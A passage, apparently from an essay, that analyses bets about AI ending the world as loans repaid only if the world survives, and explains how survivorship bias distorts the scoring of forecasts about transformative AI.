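The bet is in effect a loan that Yudkowsky need not repay if the world ends. He repays double after 13 years, which is a real interest rate of about 5.5 per cent a year. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2 per cent, he would have owed $129 in 2030 instead of $200, so the bet is worth taking only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by then is above 35 per cent. If he would otherwise have borrowed at 5.5 per cent, he could accept the bet even if he had no fear of AI. So we can infer his beliefs from the bet only if we know the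 rate at which he could have borrowed.

Yudkowsky may not have taken the odds very seriously either. Rob Bensinger, a colleague in the same discussion, recalled that Yudkowsky had called the bet "kind of a joke". Yudkowsky had said he was imagining what he could gain from Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets, and the most he felt he could reasonably ask for was that the world not end before 2030.

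A bet on whether AI raises world growth to 10 per cent before it ends the world could work in the same way. Christiano would pay Yudkowsky now and get back a larger sum if the boom came first. The bet would need a final date, or Yudkowsky could keep the money for as long as neither event happened. If Christiano won, he would also collect in a much richer world, where the money might matter less to him.

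Paying in advance gives both sides a reason to bet, but the results are still a biased record of who was right, because they only include cases where people survive. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a technology comes before transformative AI, a 20 per cent chance that AI comes first and people survive, and a 20 per cent chance that AI comes first and nobody does. Across many such cases, survivors would find that the technology had come first 75 per cent of the time (60 out of 80). A forecaster who had correctly said 60 per cent would look too pessimistic, and one who had said 75 per cent would look perfectly calibrated.
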